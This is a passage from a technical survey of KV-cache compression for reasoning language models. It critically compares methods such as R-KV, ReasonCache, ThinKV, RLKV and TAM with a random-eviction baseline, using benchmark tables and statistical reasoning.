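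| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | AIME 2024 | 4,096 | 33% | 65.7 | 67.5 | 54.3 |

R-KV beat SnapKV at every budget, often by a wide margin. However, the paper slightly overstates its results when it calls the compression lossless at 34 and 10 percent of the cache for the 8B model and at 54 and 25 percent for the 14B model. Only the 10 percent figure holds exactly, while the other three scores are between 1 and 2 points below the full cache. The paper also reports 105 percent of full-cache accuracy for the 8B model with 16 percent of the cache and for the 14B model with 33 percent, but the scores in its table give 108 and 103 percent.

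Expressing the budget as a share of output length also makes compression look more impressive on long outputs. The 8B model writes about 2,979 tokens on a MATH-500 problem and 15,536 on an AIME problem. The budget it needs to come close to full accuracy rises only from 1,024 to 1,536 tokens, so the share falls from 34 to 10 percent. Padding the traces with useless text would lower the share further. The budget in tokens is more informative for an operator short of memory.

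Failed attempts lower the share further. Behnam, Sobhani and colleagues (2026) found in *RoCoKV* that most of the 8B model's traces end early and that the very long ones are often wrong. The many long failures raise the average length, so 1,536 tokens may be well over 10 percent of the trace on a typical problem the model solves.

### What similar keys measure

R-KV uses similarity between keys as a proxy for repeated meaning, but that similarity also depends on the tokens' positions. TriAttention reports that in most heads, keys barely vary in direction before the position rotation, and programs usually cache them after it. Two tokens with different meanings may therefore have similar keys because of the distance between them, and two identical sentences may have different keys because they are far apart.

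Scoring single tokens can also break up a statement. In *SkipKV*, Tian, Azizi and colleagues (2025) examined the tokens R-KV kept as a model evaluated (1 + 2i)6 − 3i. The cache held fragments of the answer, with the pair (6, 9) reduced to "(, 9)", and the model rechecked its result eight times. They suspect that such gaps cause extra checking, which would help explain why R-KV tends to lengthen outputs. SkipKV therefore compares whole sentences by averaging the model's internal vectors over each one. When two sentences' similarity exceeds 0.95, it evicts the earlier one first. On AIME 2024, adding this rule to R-KV let the model solve one more of the 30 problems at each of three budgets.

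Keys also give no information about the size of the value vectors. *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a small fraction of these vectors are abnormally large and that evicting them makes the model repeat itself until it reaches the length limit. Removing duplicates also removes a safeguard, because restated values are likely to survive random deletion, as *Random Attention* (2026) points out.

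RoCoKV, by Behnam and colleagues, compares each key with the average of the latest 8, which takes much less computation than comparing every pair, and lowers the attention score of tokens that match. It also reads more of the cache when the model is uncertain about the next token. At a budget of 128, the similarity penalty alone solved no AIME 2025 problems with either of two models. The uncertainty rule alone scored 10.0 and 11.3 percent, and combining the two raised the scores to 14.6 and 18.8 percent. Key similarity thus helped as a correction to a better signal. R-KV showed much the same pattern, and redundancy alone also did badly there.

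### Sharing memory between similar steps

ReasonCache, also called MemShare, removes duplicate storage without deleting any positions from the trace. Serving programs such as vLLM divide the cache into blocks of a fixed number of tokens and keep a table of where each request's blocks are in memory. Two entries can point to the same block. When a new step closely resembles an earlier one, ReasonCache points the new step's entries to the earlier step's blocks and frees the duplicate blocks. The program counts how many entries use each block and frees a shared block only when no entry uses it.

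A candidate has to pass up to three checks:

- **Words.** ReasonCache computes the cosine similarity of the token counts and multiplies it by the ratio of the shorter step's length to the longer one's. The result must exceed 0.9 − 0.2m, where m is the average similarity of the new step to all earlier ones. If m is 0.5, the threshold is 0.8. The rule is thus more lenient when the trace is already repetitive.
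- **Structure.** For mathematics and code, it converts both steps into trees of operators and operands and rejects the match if the trees differ at all. This separates 2x + 5 = 10 from 2x − 5 = 10.
- **Vectors.** It measures the distance between the two blocks' keys and values, averaged over all layers, and accepts the closest 80 percent of candidates.

Chen and colleagues also prove that a small change in a key or value changes the output of attention only slightly. The proof covers a single attention computation, not how small errors add up over dozens of layers and thousands of tokens, so the case for the method depends on the test results.

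The tests covered three models of 14 to 32 billion parameters and seven benchmarks in code, mathematics, science and long documents. ReasonCache saved an average of 17 to 22 percent of cache memory, and average accuracy fell by 1.2 to 2.1 points. Sharing the same amount of memory between randomly chosen blocks lowered accuracy from about 70 percent to between 32 and 37 percent. This shows that the choice of blocks matters, but random sharing is a harsh comparison because it gives a token the keys and values of an unrelated step, which is probably worse than having no entry at all.

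The vector check was essential. With R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on MATH-500, the word check alone gave 78.0 percent, the word and structure checks together 82.2, and all three 91.8, against 92.7 for the full cache. Replacing the word counts with a separate model's measure of sentence meaning didn't improve the result. For sharing, having interchangeable cached vectors apparently matters more than having the same meaning.

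Average throughput rose by 43 to 59 percent. Saving a fifth of the memory makes room for only about a quarter more requests, so something else must account for part of the gain. ReasonCache's cache keeps growing with the trace, whereas R-KV's stays within a fixed budget, so ReasonCache saves much less memory on a long trace. However, it fits into existing serving software more easily because it works with whole blocks.

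### Pruning whole steps

In *Think Clearly*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) mainly aim to improve a model's answers. They noticed that the marker a model writes to end its reasoning attends mostly to passages that begin a line of argument or sum up a conclusion, and very little to abandoned attempts. This attention could show which steps to delete, but a model normally writes the marker only when the trace is complete.

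Think Clearly therefore inserts the marker early, after every 200 tokens (100 for the Llama model), preceded by a short instruction that time is up and the model should summarize. It records how much attention the marker gives to each earlier token, without having the model write the summary. It then splits the trace into steps at words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Therefore", and ranks the steps by their average attention. It deletes a set number of tokens, starting with the lowest-ranked step and, within each step, with the tokens that got the least attention. Finally, it removes the inserted text and lets the model continue.

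Here, a step is "redundant" if it gets little attention at a provisional end of the trace. The method does not check whether one step repeats another, so if Cai and colleagues are right that repeated conclusions attract attention, it may well keep some of them.

The accuracy gains, in percent, were largest on competition problems:

| Benchmark | Qwen-7B, full cache | Qwen-7B, pruned | Llama-8B, full cache | Llama-8B, pruned |
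|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 87.0 | 87.2 | 81.0 | 83.8 |
| Minerva Math | 59.9 | 60.5 | 45.9 | 48.1 |
| GaoKao | 65.8 | 67.1 | 67.1 | 69.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 36.7 | 46.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 36.7 | 13.3 | 23.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 75.0 | 82.5 | 75.0 | 77.5 |
| Average | 57.9 | 63.4 | 52.6 | 55.9 |

In these runs, the average cache shrank by only about 3 percent for the Qwen model and less than 1 percent for the Llama model. When Choi and colleagues compressed the cache more heavily, using a 1.5B model on MATH-500, accuracy fell from 42.6 percent to 40.2 percent with half the cache and 36.0 percent with a quarter.

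### Accuracy above the full cache

R-KV and Think Clearly both sometimes beat the full cache, and Choi and colleagues argue that a model reasons better without the distraction of redundant text. Their evidence for this is thin. The Qwen model solved only three more problems on AIME 2024 and four more on AIME 2025, in runs with a single fixed random seed. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) repeated such tests with 20 seeds for each of nine models and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. When Choi and colleagues deleted tokens at random, the AIME 2025 score still rose from 23.3 to 33.3 percent, so most of the gain on that test appeared without any attempt to identify redundant steps.

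Their limit of 8,192 tokens also matters. With a full cache, the Llama model scored 33.3 percent on AIME 2024, but 49.8 percent in Cai and colleagues' tests, which allowed 32,768 tokens. Under the lower limit, a method can raise the score just by making the model finish sooner. The pruned Qwen model's 36.7 percent on AIME 2025 is also close to the 34.2 percent that the TriAttention researchers measured for the same model with a full cache.

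The evidence for R-KV's gain is stronger for the 8B model than for the 14B model. With 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, the standard error of the difference between two scores is at most about 1.6 points. The 8B model's gain of 4.1 points at a budget of 2,560 is two and a half times that, and R-KV beat the full cache at every budget from 1,536 to 3,072. The 14B model's gain of 1.8 points could easily be due to chance.

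Even if the gain is real, it may be specific to the 8B model. R-KV scored below the full cache in all eight TriAttention comparisons, though some of those used smaller budgets. Tian and colleagues found the same with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024, where R-KV scored between 33.3 and 36.7 percent in batches of ten and the full cache scored 46.7. The complete SkipKV method reached 53.3, but besides removing similar sentences, it steers the model towards shorter reasoning and groups requests of similar length. With only the sentence removal added, the score was at most 40.0.

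Looping may explain the difference between models. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that models distilled from a larger model can loop far more often than the larger model does. If deleting copies sometimes breaks a loop, it would help these distilled models and do little for others. This is only a guess. Looping became rarer at higher sampling temperatures, so the effect may be small at the temperature of 0.6 that Cai and colleagues used.

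In Tian and colleagues' traces, the share of near-identical sentences was up to 1.7 times as high in wrong answers as in right ones. But a model stuck on a hard problem will probably repeat itself, so the repetition may be a symptom of failure rather than its cause. Kang and colleagues tested removal more directly by stopping the model after it had produced a few plausible answers, which removed many of the later checks. The model wrote 24.5 percent fewer tokens, and accuracy fell by up to 2.9 points.

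## Interventions on reasoning steps and compression by type of thought

Attention weights and repeated phrases are indirect evidence that a step matters. A more direct test is to change the step and see what happens to the rest of the trace. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this with single sentences. Their goal was to understand reasoning models, but researchers at Georgia Tech and Nvidia soon adapted two of their measurements to design ThinKV, which compresses parts of a trace differently according to the type of thought they contain.

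### Replacing one sentence

Bogdan and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. For each problem, they took one trace with a correct answer and one with an incorrect answer. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. They used GPT-4o to sort the sentences into eight types. The most common were active computation (33 percent), fact retrieval (20 percent), plan generation (16 percent) and uncertainty management (14 percent), which includes backtracking.

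Earlier researchers measured a sentence's importance by stopping the model before and after it to force an answer. By that measure, calculations matter most, because the forced answer changes as soon as the model computes something new. But an earlier sentence may have made the calculation inevitable, and this method doesn't measure that sentence's effect.

Counterfactual importance avoids the problem by letting the model finish. To score a sentence S, Bogdan and colleagues proceeded as follows:

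1. They had the model continue the trace 100 times from just after S and recorded the final answers.
2. They had it continue 100 times from just before S, so that it wrote some other sentence in that place and then everything after it.
3. They dropped the runs in which the replacement meant much the same as S. For this they turned both sentences into vectors with a separate model and set the limit at a cosine similarity of 0.8, the median for all replacements.
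4. They compared the two sets of final answers by their KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

importance(S) = Σₐ p_without(a) · ln(p_without(a) / p_with(a))

The sum runs over the possible final answers a. If the model is right 80 percent of the time with the sentence and 50 percent of the time with a different one, and all its wrong answers are the same, the importance is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22.

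In one of the problems, the model has to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It multiplies five digits by four bits and gets 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. Sentence 12 of the model's reasoning raises the possibility that a leading zero matters, and sentence 13 proposes converting the number to decimal and counting the bits. The chance of a right final answer falls between sentences 6 and 12, then jumps at sentence 13. Forcing the model to answer right after sentence 13 doesn't reveal the jump, because the model hasn't yet done the conversion.

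Plan generation and uncertainty management scored higher on counterfactual importance than fact retrieval and active computation. Self-checking scored low. Bogdan and colleagues also found that plan generation and uncertainty management scored higher than active computation in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the same ten problems.

The scores for calculations are also the least certain. The model tends to write the same calculation again, so few replacements pass the filter, and the estimate becomes noisy with fewer than about ten. More important for compression, the measure covers a sentence's whole effect, including its effect on what the model wrote next. Eviction happens later, when the sentence has already had much of that effect.

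### Receiver heads and blocked attention

Bogdan and colleagues then looked for attention heads that focus on important sentences. For each head, they averaged the attention weights between each pair of sentences, then computed how much attention each sentence received from later sentences at least four places away. In some heads, a few sentences received far more attention than the rest. They measured this unevenness with kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the others, and called the heads with high kurtosis receiver heads.

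To check that these heads play a stable role, they computed each head's kurtosis separately on two halves of the problems and found a correlation of 0.67 between the two sets of values. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tended to favour the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads. But the correlation was already 0.45 for randomly chosen heads, so much of that agreement isn't specific to receiver heads.

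Receiver heads attended most to plan generation, uncertainty management and self-checking, and little to active computation. Self-checks therefore attract attention without having much effect on the answer, which fits Kang and colleagues' finding that most reflections leave the answer unchanged. This suggests that evicting tokens by attention alone is risky.

The third measurement most closely resembles eviction. Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, without changing the text of the trace. They measured how much the model's predictions changed for each later sentence. Such gaps never occur in training, so the predictions may change because of the gap itself as well as the missing information.

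They compared the three measurements by Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and would be 1 if two measures put everything in the same order:

| Measures compared | Mean correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and effect of resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Receiver-head attention and effect of blocking | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Blocking and resampling, all sentence pairs | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
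| Blocking and resampling, pairs under five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

The agreement is consistent but weak. Blocking and resampling correlated positively in 19 of the 20 traces, and receiver-head attention and resampling did in 18. But a correlation of 0.22 means one ranking accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Some of the gap is sampling noise, and the measures aren't meant to capture exactly the same thing. Still, an eviction rule that kept the sentences receiver heads attend to would often keep different sentences than a rule based on measured effects would.

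Switching off receiver heads had a similarly modest effect. On 32 problems, with 16 attempts at each, the intact model solved 64.1 percent. Bogdan and colleagues removed either the receiver heads, which are those with the highest kurtosis, or the same number of other heads from the same layers. Removing 128 of the 1,920 heads made no significant difference in either case. With 256 removed, accuracy was 48.8 percent without receiver heads and 52.7 percent without the others, too close to tell apart. Only removing 512 heads, more than a quarter of the total, produced a clear gap, with accuracy at 27.7 percent without receiver heads and 37.3 percent without the others. Receiver heads seem to matter somewhat more than other heads, but the model's reasoning does not depend on any small group of them.

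### Three types of thought

In *ThinKV*, Ramachandran, Neseem and colleagues (2025) write that Thought Anchors inspired their measure of importance. They work with segments instead of sentences, and take their three segment types from SEAL, an earlier method for steering reasoning models. Reasoning segments (R) contain systematic thinking, execution segments (E) contain calculations or code, and transition segments (T) contain doubt and backtracking.

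A compression method has to recognise types of thought while the model is writing. Keyword lists are unreliable because models phrase things in many ways, so ThinKV uses attention sparsity, the share of earlier tokens whose attention weight is below 1 percent of the largest weight at that step. If the largest weight is 0.2, the limit is 0.002, and if 900 of 1,000 tokens fall below it, the sparsity is 0.9. In some layers, sparsity clusters around three levels. It is highest in transitions, which draw on few earlier tokens, lower in reasoning, and lowest in execution, where the model uses many nearby results.

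The two thresholds between these levels come from a calibration run on 100 sample prompts. For each prompt and layer, Ramachandran and colleagues draw a smoothed curve of the sparsity values and find the low points between its peaks. They average these low points over the prompts and four layers with three clear peaks. Using all 32 layers of the 8B Llama model lowered accuracy because many layers have blurred levels or more than three levels. During generation, ThinKV measures sparsity in the four chosen layers once every 128 tokens and assigns one thought type to the whole segment.

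To rank the types, Ramachandran and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-20B's final answers with and without each segment, using KL divergence and 50 runs. On AIME problems and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, R segments were the most important, followed by E and then T. A few transitions were unusually important, and these contained backtracking. Their poster for the same work gives a weaker ordering, R ≥ E > T.

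They also repeated the blocking experiment with segments. After each transition, everything before it had less influence on what followed, so they let transitions trigger eviction. But influence might also fade with distance, and attention maps like theirs don't separate that effect from the effect of transitions.

### Precision and retention

ThinKV both quantizes and evicts. Based on the ranking, reasoning would get 8 bits, execution 4 and transitions 2, but reasoning segments did about as well with 4 bits, so the tested version uses 4 bits for both reasoning and execution and 2 for transitions. The prompt counts as reasoning, so it also gets 4 bits. Each 2-bit number is −1, 0 or 1, multiplied by a scale shared by 16 numbers.

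The cache averaged about 3.4 bits per number. If that figure excludes the shared scales, roughly 30 percent of the stored tokens were in transitions. Storing everything at 4 bits would have taken only about 18 percent more memory, so most of the saving from quantization doesn't depend on the type of thought.

When a transition segment ends, ThinKV evicts tokens from every earlier segment to shrink it to the next size in the series 64, 32, 16, 8, 4. The schedule is the same for all three types of thought. To choose which tokens to keep, ThinKV groups a segment's keys into as many clusters as there are tokens to be kept, then keeps the entry at the centre of each cluster. This is meant to preserve a varied sample of the segment, and it doesn't take into account which tokens received attention.

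Suppose a model repeats the pattern of reasoning, execution and transition, with 128 tokens in each segment. The table shows how many entries remain after each of the first three transitions.

| Segment | Type | After 384 tokens | After 768 tokens | After 1,152 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 64 | 32 | 16 |
| 2 | E | 64 | 32 | 16 |
| 3 | T | 128 | 64 | 32 |
| 4 | R | – | 64 | 32 |
| 5 | E | – | 64 | 32 |
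| 6 | T | – | 128 | 64 |
| 7 | R | – | – | 64 |
| 8 | E | – | – | 64 |
| 9 | T | – | – | 128 |
| Total | | 256 | 384 | 448 |

The trace grew by 768 tokens between the first and third transitions, while the cache grew by only 192. If a model goes a long time without a transition and the cache exceeds its budget, ThinKV shrinks the oldest segment of the least important type, starting with transition segments.

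How much of a segment ThinKV keeps depends mainly on how many transitions have followed it. In effect, ThinKV thins out old text gradually, whereas StreamingLLM cuts it off. A segment's type affects its precision and when it is evicted relative to other segments once the budget runs out. Using three types gave better accuracy on LiveCodeBench than using one or two, but with fewer than three there is no transition to trigger early eviction, so the comparison also changes when eviction happens.

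Each segment keeps at least four entries, which limits how small the cache can get. A trace of 32,768 tokens has 256 segments, so it needs at least 1,024 entries, which is the whole budget in most of the tests.

### Accuracy and endless loops

Ramachandran and colleagues report the accuracy of R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 30 AIME problems, half from 2024 and half from 2025. Accuracy was 50.0 percent with the full cache. With a cache budget of 512 tokens, it was 46.7 percent for ThinKV and 40.0 percent for R-KV. With 1,024 tokens, it was 50.0 percent for ThinKV and 46.7 percent for R-KV, a difference of one problem. With 2,048 tokens, both methods matched the full cache.

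A budget of 1,024 gave these results, in percent:

| Model | Benchmark | Full cache | ThinKV |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | AIME | 53.3 | 50.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench | 47.9 | 45.8 |
| QwQ-32B | AIME | 73.3 | 70.3 |
| QwQ-32B | LiveCodeBench | 55.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | LiveCodeBench | 55.6 | 53.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | LiveCodeBench | 77.8 | 76.4 |
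| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | LiveCodeBench | 61.8 | 59.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | LiveCodeBench | 69.4 | 67.5 |

The paper reports a loss of 1 percent or less at this budget for most models and datasets, but the loss is larger in eight of these nine comparisons, reaching 5 points. (The 20B model also scores higher here than the much larger model in the same family, so scores in different rows probably come from different set-ups.) The losses are still small for a cache of 1,024 tokens, which is 11 percent of the average AIME trace of 9,020 tokens. The paper's lower figure, under 3.67 percent of the memory, includes the saving from quantization.

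ThinKV also outperformed methods that only quantize. KIVI, which stores every number in 2 bits, scored 40.0 percent on AIME with the 14B model, 10 points below ThinKV. Quantization alone could make the 8B model's output up to 5.1 times as long, which used up the memory saved. Adding eviction prevented most of this. With GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench, eviction alone scored 62.5 percent at 512 tokens, 76.9 at 1,024 and 77.8 at 2,048. The smaller entries made room for more requests at once, and Ramachandran and colleagues report up to 5.8 times the throughput of R-KV. Other researchers who reran ThinKV got weaker accuracy.

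Letting segments shrink to nothing instead of to four entries sharply reduced accuracy and made the model loop endlessly. In one example, GPT-OSS-20B works on a word problem about a walk and a coffee stop. It correctly reaches the equation x² − 6.4x + 2.4 = 0, where x is the number of hours spent in the coffee shop. Instead of then applying the quadratic formula, it restates the equation in pieces and repeatedly writes that it is stuck and failing.

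Ramachandran and colleagues attribute this to the loss of a transition thought and conclude that some trace of each transition has to stay in the cache. A missing fact is an unlikely cause, because the model could have solved the equation from its latest line alone. It may have lost the signal that it had already tried something. Alternatively, deleting the whole segment may have removed one of the unusually large value vectors whose eviction *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models* found to cause loops. Keeping four entries from different clusters might preserve such a vector by chance. The example is consistent with both explanations, and the accuracy test doesn't isolate the effect of losing transitions because it allowed segments of every type to be removed entirely.

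### Why the two rankings of doubt differ

Bogdan and colleagues found that doubt and backtracking are among the most important parts of a trace, while Ramachandran and colleagues ranked transitions last. The results look contradictory because both groups used a measure they call counterfactual importance, but the studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict.

ThinKV and Thought Anchors use different labels and apply them to different units of text. Sentence 13 of the hexadecimal problem, the turning point of that trace, begins with "Alternatively", which ThinKV lists as a typical transition word, but Thought Anchors labels the sentence as plan generation. Sentences in the Thought Anchors traces average about 29 tokens, so a ThinKV segment puts four or five of them under one label. In a geometry trace that Ramachandran and colleagues annotated, the segment labelled as reasoning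 consists largely of doubts about whether the diagonals of a rhombus are perpendicular. The transition segment after it continues the same doubts and adds some trigonometry, and the next segment starts in the middle of a sentence. Much of what Bogdan and colleagues would call uncertainty therefore counts as reasoning in ThinKV.

The two groups also looked at different parts of the trace. Bogdan and colleagues left out everything after the model had settled on an answer, meaning that it gave that answer in more than 98 percent of continuations. They also chose problems on which the model was undecided, where a change of direction can easily change the result. ThinKV's measure covers all segments, including late checks of an answer that is no longer in doubt. Such checks would lower the average for transitions, and this difference in coverage may well be the largest between the two studies.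 Ramachandran and colleagues noticed exceptions, the transitions in which the model really backtracks, and Thought Anchors ranks these near the top.

The models also differed. Both models in Thought Anchors are distilled from R1, while GPT-OSS-20B comes from OpenAI. ThinKV's definition does not filter out replacements with the same meaning, but that probably explains little, because the filter matters most for calculations, which ThinKV ranks above transitions.

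Both rankings could be right without leading to different caches. A sentence such as "let me try another way" can change the whole course of a solution, but its cache entry may be nearly useless 500 tokens later, when the model is well into the new approach. ThinKV's design is consistent with this, since it treats transitions as turning points but stores them in little memory. The evidence from receiver heads is harder to reconcile with it, because those heads attend to sentences of doubt from some distance. However, they also attend to self-checks, which had little effect.

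### Finding the heads that need a full cache

Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?*, applied the intervention to heads instead of steps. They limited how far back a head could look and measured whether the model still solved its problems. Their method, RLKV, gives each key-value head a number α between 0 and 1, called a gate, and mixes two versions of the head's output:

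output = α · (attention to everything) + (1 − α) · (attention to the first and latest tokens only)

The model's own weights stay fixed. For the 8B Llama model, that leaves only 256 gates to train.

Du and colleagues train the gates by reinforcement learning. The model makes four attempts at each problem, and training favours gate settings under which more attempts succeed. A penalty proportional to the average gate value pushes all the gates towards zero, so a gate stays high only if closing it would reduce the number of correct answers. If the gates fall too low, the model stops solving problems and gets no more rewards, while the penalty continues to push the gates down. To prevent this, RLKV trains on 3,000 problems that the model can already solve and multiplies the penalty by eʳ − 1, where r is the average reward. The factor is about 1 at r = 0.7, and the penalty switches off below a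 set reward. Training took several hours on two A100 chips.

Afterwards, the heads with the highest gates keep a full cache and the others keep only the first 16 and latest 64 tokens. The table shows how the 8B Llama model's MATH-500 score changed with the share of heads given a short cache and with the size of that cache. With a full cache for every head, the model scored 80.8 percent.

| Tokens kept in short caches | 20% of heads | 40% | 60% | 80% |
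|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 + 64 | 78.2 | 79.4 | 75.0 | 40.6 |
| 32 + 128 | 82.2 | 81.8 | 80.4 | 55.6 |
| 64 + 256 | 79.8 | 80.2 | 79.2 | 64.6 |

The reasoning heads that RLKV selects seem to matter. Two of the three models lost accuracy much faster when Du and colleagues shortened the caches of the highest-ranked heads first than when they started with random heads or with the retrieval heads that look up facts. In the third model, Qwen3-4B, shortening the retrieval heads' caches hurt accuracy about as much. Models mostly kept reasoning fluently until they reached the length limit when the retrieval heads' caches were shortened, but tended to loop or give wrong answers when the reasoning heads' caches were.

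Du and colleagues trained the gates on traces of at most 8,000 tokens, but the resulting selection still worked on questions with 64,000 tokens of input. The 8B model scored 52.5 percent with short caches in 40 percent of its heads, compared with 49.3 percent with the full cache. R-KV fell into repetition and scored zero at every setting, even when it kept 80 percent of the cache. The very long prompts, which R-KV wasn't designed for, may have contributed as much to this failure as its choice of tokens.

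RLKV saves much less memory than a fixed budget does. With short caches in 60 percent of heads, a 32,000-token trace in the 8B model takes about 1.7 GB, and the amount grows with the trace. R-KV with a budget of 1,536 tokens takes 0.2 GB regardless of trace length.

Du and colleagues believe they are the first to identify specific heads that are essential for reasoning, but this is debatable because Bogdan and colleagues had described receiver heads the year before. The two groups may have found some of the same heads, because a receiver head attends to sentences far back in the trace and would lose most of its targets if it could attend only to the latest 64 tokens. Neither group checked for overlap. RLKV's test is more relevant to compression because it shortens a head's cache rather than removing the head.

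### Dividing a budget among steps

*Thought-Aware KV Cache Compaction for Reasoning via Adaptive Attention Matching* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) introduces TAM, a method that varies the cache budget between parts of the trace. TAM builds on Attention Matching, a method from *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (2026) that replaces a long stretch of cache with a few entries that have nearly the same effect on attention.

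When an ordinary eviction rule deletes many tokens that each receive a little attention, the newer text takes over their share, because attention weights add up to one. Attention Matching compensates by adding a number β to the attention score of each entry it keeps. If one key stands in for five similar ones, a β of ln 5, or about 1.6, makes it count five times. The method then adjusts the values so that the head's output stays close to the original for a sample of queries.

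TAM splits the trace at blank lines and measures each segment's share of attention, w, from the latest tokens. With n for the segment's length and t for the number of entries it may keep, Liu and colleagues assume that the error in a segment grows with n/t and matters in proportion to w. The total error, Σ w·n/t, is smallest when

t ∝ √(w · n)

If a 400-token segment gets 4 percent of the attention and a 100-token segment gets 36 percent, the square roots of length times attention share are 4 and 6. Out of 100 entries, the long segment therefore gets 40 and the short one 60. Dividing the entries by length alone would give them 80 and 20. TAM also keeps unchanged any token that gets more than three times the average attention.

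Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B with a tenth of the cache. On MATH-500, TAM scored 67.8 percent, compared with 64.6 for compressing all segments at the same rate, 52.4 for plain eviction and 71.2 for the full cache. On AIME 2024, the scores were 60.0, 56.7, 46.7 and 63.3, in the same order. Dividing the budget by segment therefore gained 16 of 500 problems on MATH-500 and one problem on AIME. The scores suggest that the model attempted each problem once. If so, the standard error of the difference between two independent runs on MATH-500 is about 3 points, almost as large as the 3.2-point gain. TAM's improvement over plain eviction is much larger, and most of it comes from Attention Matching.

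These scores are for a version that compresses the cache only once, so its peak memory use is as high as without compression. A version that compresses after every 1,024 tokens keeps memory use low throughout, but it scored 65.4 and 56.7 percent, about the same as equal compression done once. Each round of compression also takes 5.6 seconds on a trace of about 4,000 tokens.

TAM is "thought-aware" in a limited sense. It measures importance by recent attention, as SnapKV does, and adds it up by paragraph, but it doesn't distinguish planning from calculation or doubt. With fixed 256-token pieces instead of paragraphs, it solved one fewer AIME problem.

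### What compression took from interpretability

Of these methods, ThinKV borrows most clearly from Thought Anchors, crediting it by name for both the resampling measure and the blocking of attention. Liu and colleagues call the tokens they protect "reasoning anchors", but they don't mention Thought Anchors when they discuss earlier work or describe their method. Du and colleagues don't cite it. RaaS, R-KV and LazyEviction came out before Thought Anchors, so they can't have drawn on it.

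Ramachandran and colleagues borrowed their measurement methods from earlier work, and their results partly contradicted the earlier findings. If they had applied the Thought Anchors ranking, they would have stored doubt and backtracking at high precision. They also didn't strictly need the borrowed measure to choose the precisions, because a separate test alone would have led to much the same settings. In that test, they lowered the precision of one type of segment at a time in a 70B Llama model and measured accuracy. Transitions tolerated the lowest precision, execution was stable down to 4 bits, and the keys of reasoning segments were the most sensitive.

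The blocking experiment probably contributed more, since ThinKV's eviction timing depends on the idea, taken from that experiment, that a transition makes earlier text less relevant. ThinKV is therefore a documented example of research meant to explain models also helping to make them more efficient. It is less clear how much of ThinKV's performance depends on the borrowed ideas. Comparing it with a version that shrinks old segments at regular intervals and ignores the type of thought would help answer this.

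## Controlled tests of whether the choice of tokens matters

RaaS, R-KV, ThinKV and the other eviction rules all beat older rules in their designers' tests, but it is unclear how much of the gain comes from choosing the right tokens. One way to test this is to choose the tokens at random and keep the rest of the method the same. If accuracy barely drops, the method's ranking of tokens contributes little.

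### Deleting tokens at random

*Random Attention* tests whether the choice of tokens matters, using a method of the same name that never deletes the prompt. Once the cache exceeds its budget, each key-value head prunes the trace every 64 tokens. It keeps the latest 64 tokens, gives each older token a random number, and keeps those with the highest numbers. Each head draws its own numbers, so different heads keep different tokens.

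The researchers compared it with SnapKV, R-KV, TriAttention and VaSE, the method from *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models*. In this comparison, VaSE reserved a quarter of the budget for tokens with the largest value vectors and filled the rest by a random draw that favored tokens with more attention.

All five methods ran in the same program with the same budgets, on three sizes of Qwen3 and on Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. The six tasks were MATH-500, the 2025 and 2026 AIME, the HMMT math competition, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, and LiveCodeBench. Budgets ranged from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, about a quarter of a typical trace (a third for code). The table shows the average percentage correct across the tasks, counting the two AIME years as one task.

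| Model | Full cache | SnapKV | R-KV | VaSE | TriAttention | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.2 | 47.8 | 57.4 | 59.7 | 63.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 68.9 | 48.9 | 65.0 | 53.2 | 65.8 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.3 | 57.3 | 64.0 | 67.4 | 70.1 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.3 | 57.8 | 67.2 | 69.3 | 71.8 | 71.1 |

Random deletion and TriAttention score the same on average over the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, with gaps ranging from 2.8 points in TriAttention's favour to 2.9 in favour of random deletion. The other three scoring methods mostly do worse than random deletion. A scoring method significantly beats random deletion in only four of the 80 comparisons, and three of those four involve TriAttention. The researchers gave R-KV a favourable setting by weighting attention and redundancy equally (λ = 0.5), because the recommended λ of 0.1 scored 7 to 9 points lower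 on Qwen3-4B.

Random deletion still does 2 to 5 points worse than the full cache, so the model loses something it needed, but none of the four scores reliably identifies what to keep. Random deletion also stayed close to TriAttention at other budgets, from half the cache down to a sixteenth, when Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-reasoning were tested on mathematics and science.

### Losing the question

Random Attention and TriAttention always keep the prompt. SnapKV, R-KV and VaSE, as released, protect little or none of it, so they can evict prompt tokens to make room for the trace. The researchers therefore reran the methods with the whole prompt protected, including a recency window, which otherwise keeps only the latest tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in two of the settings.

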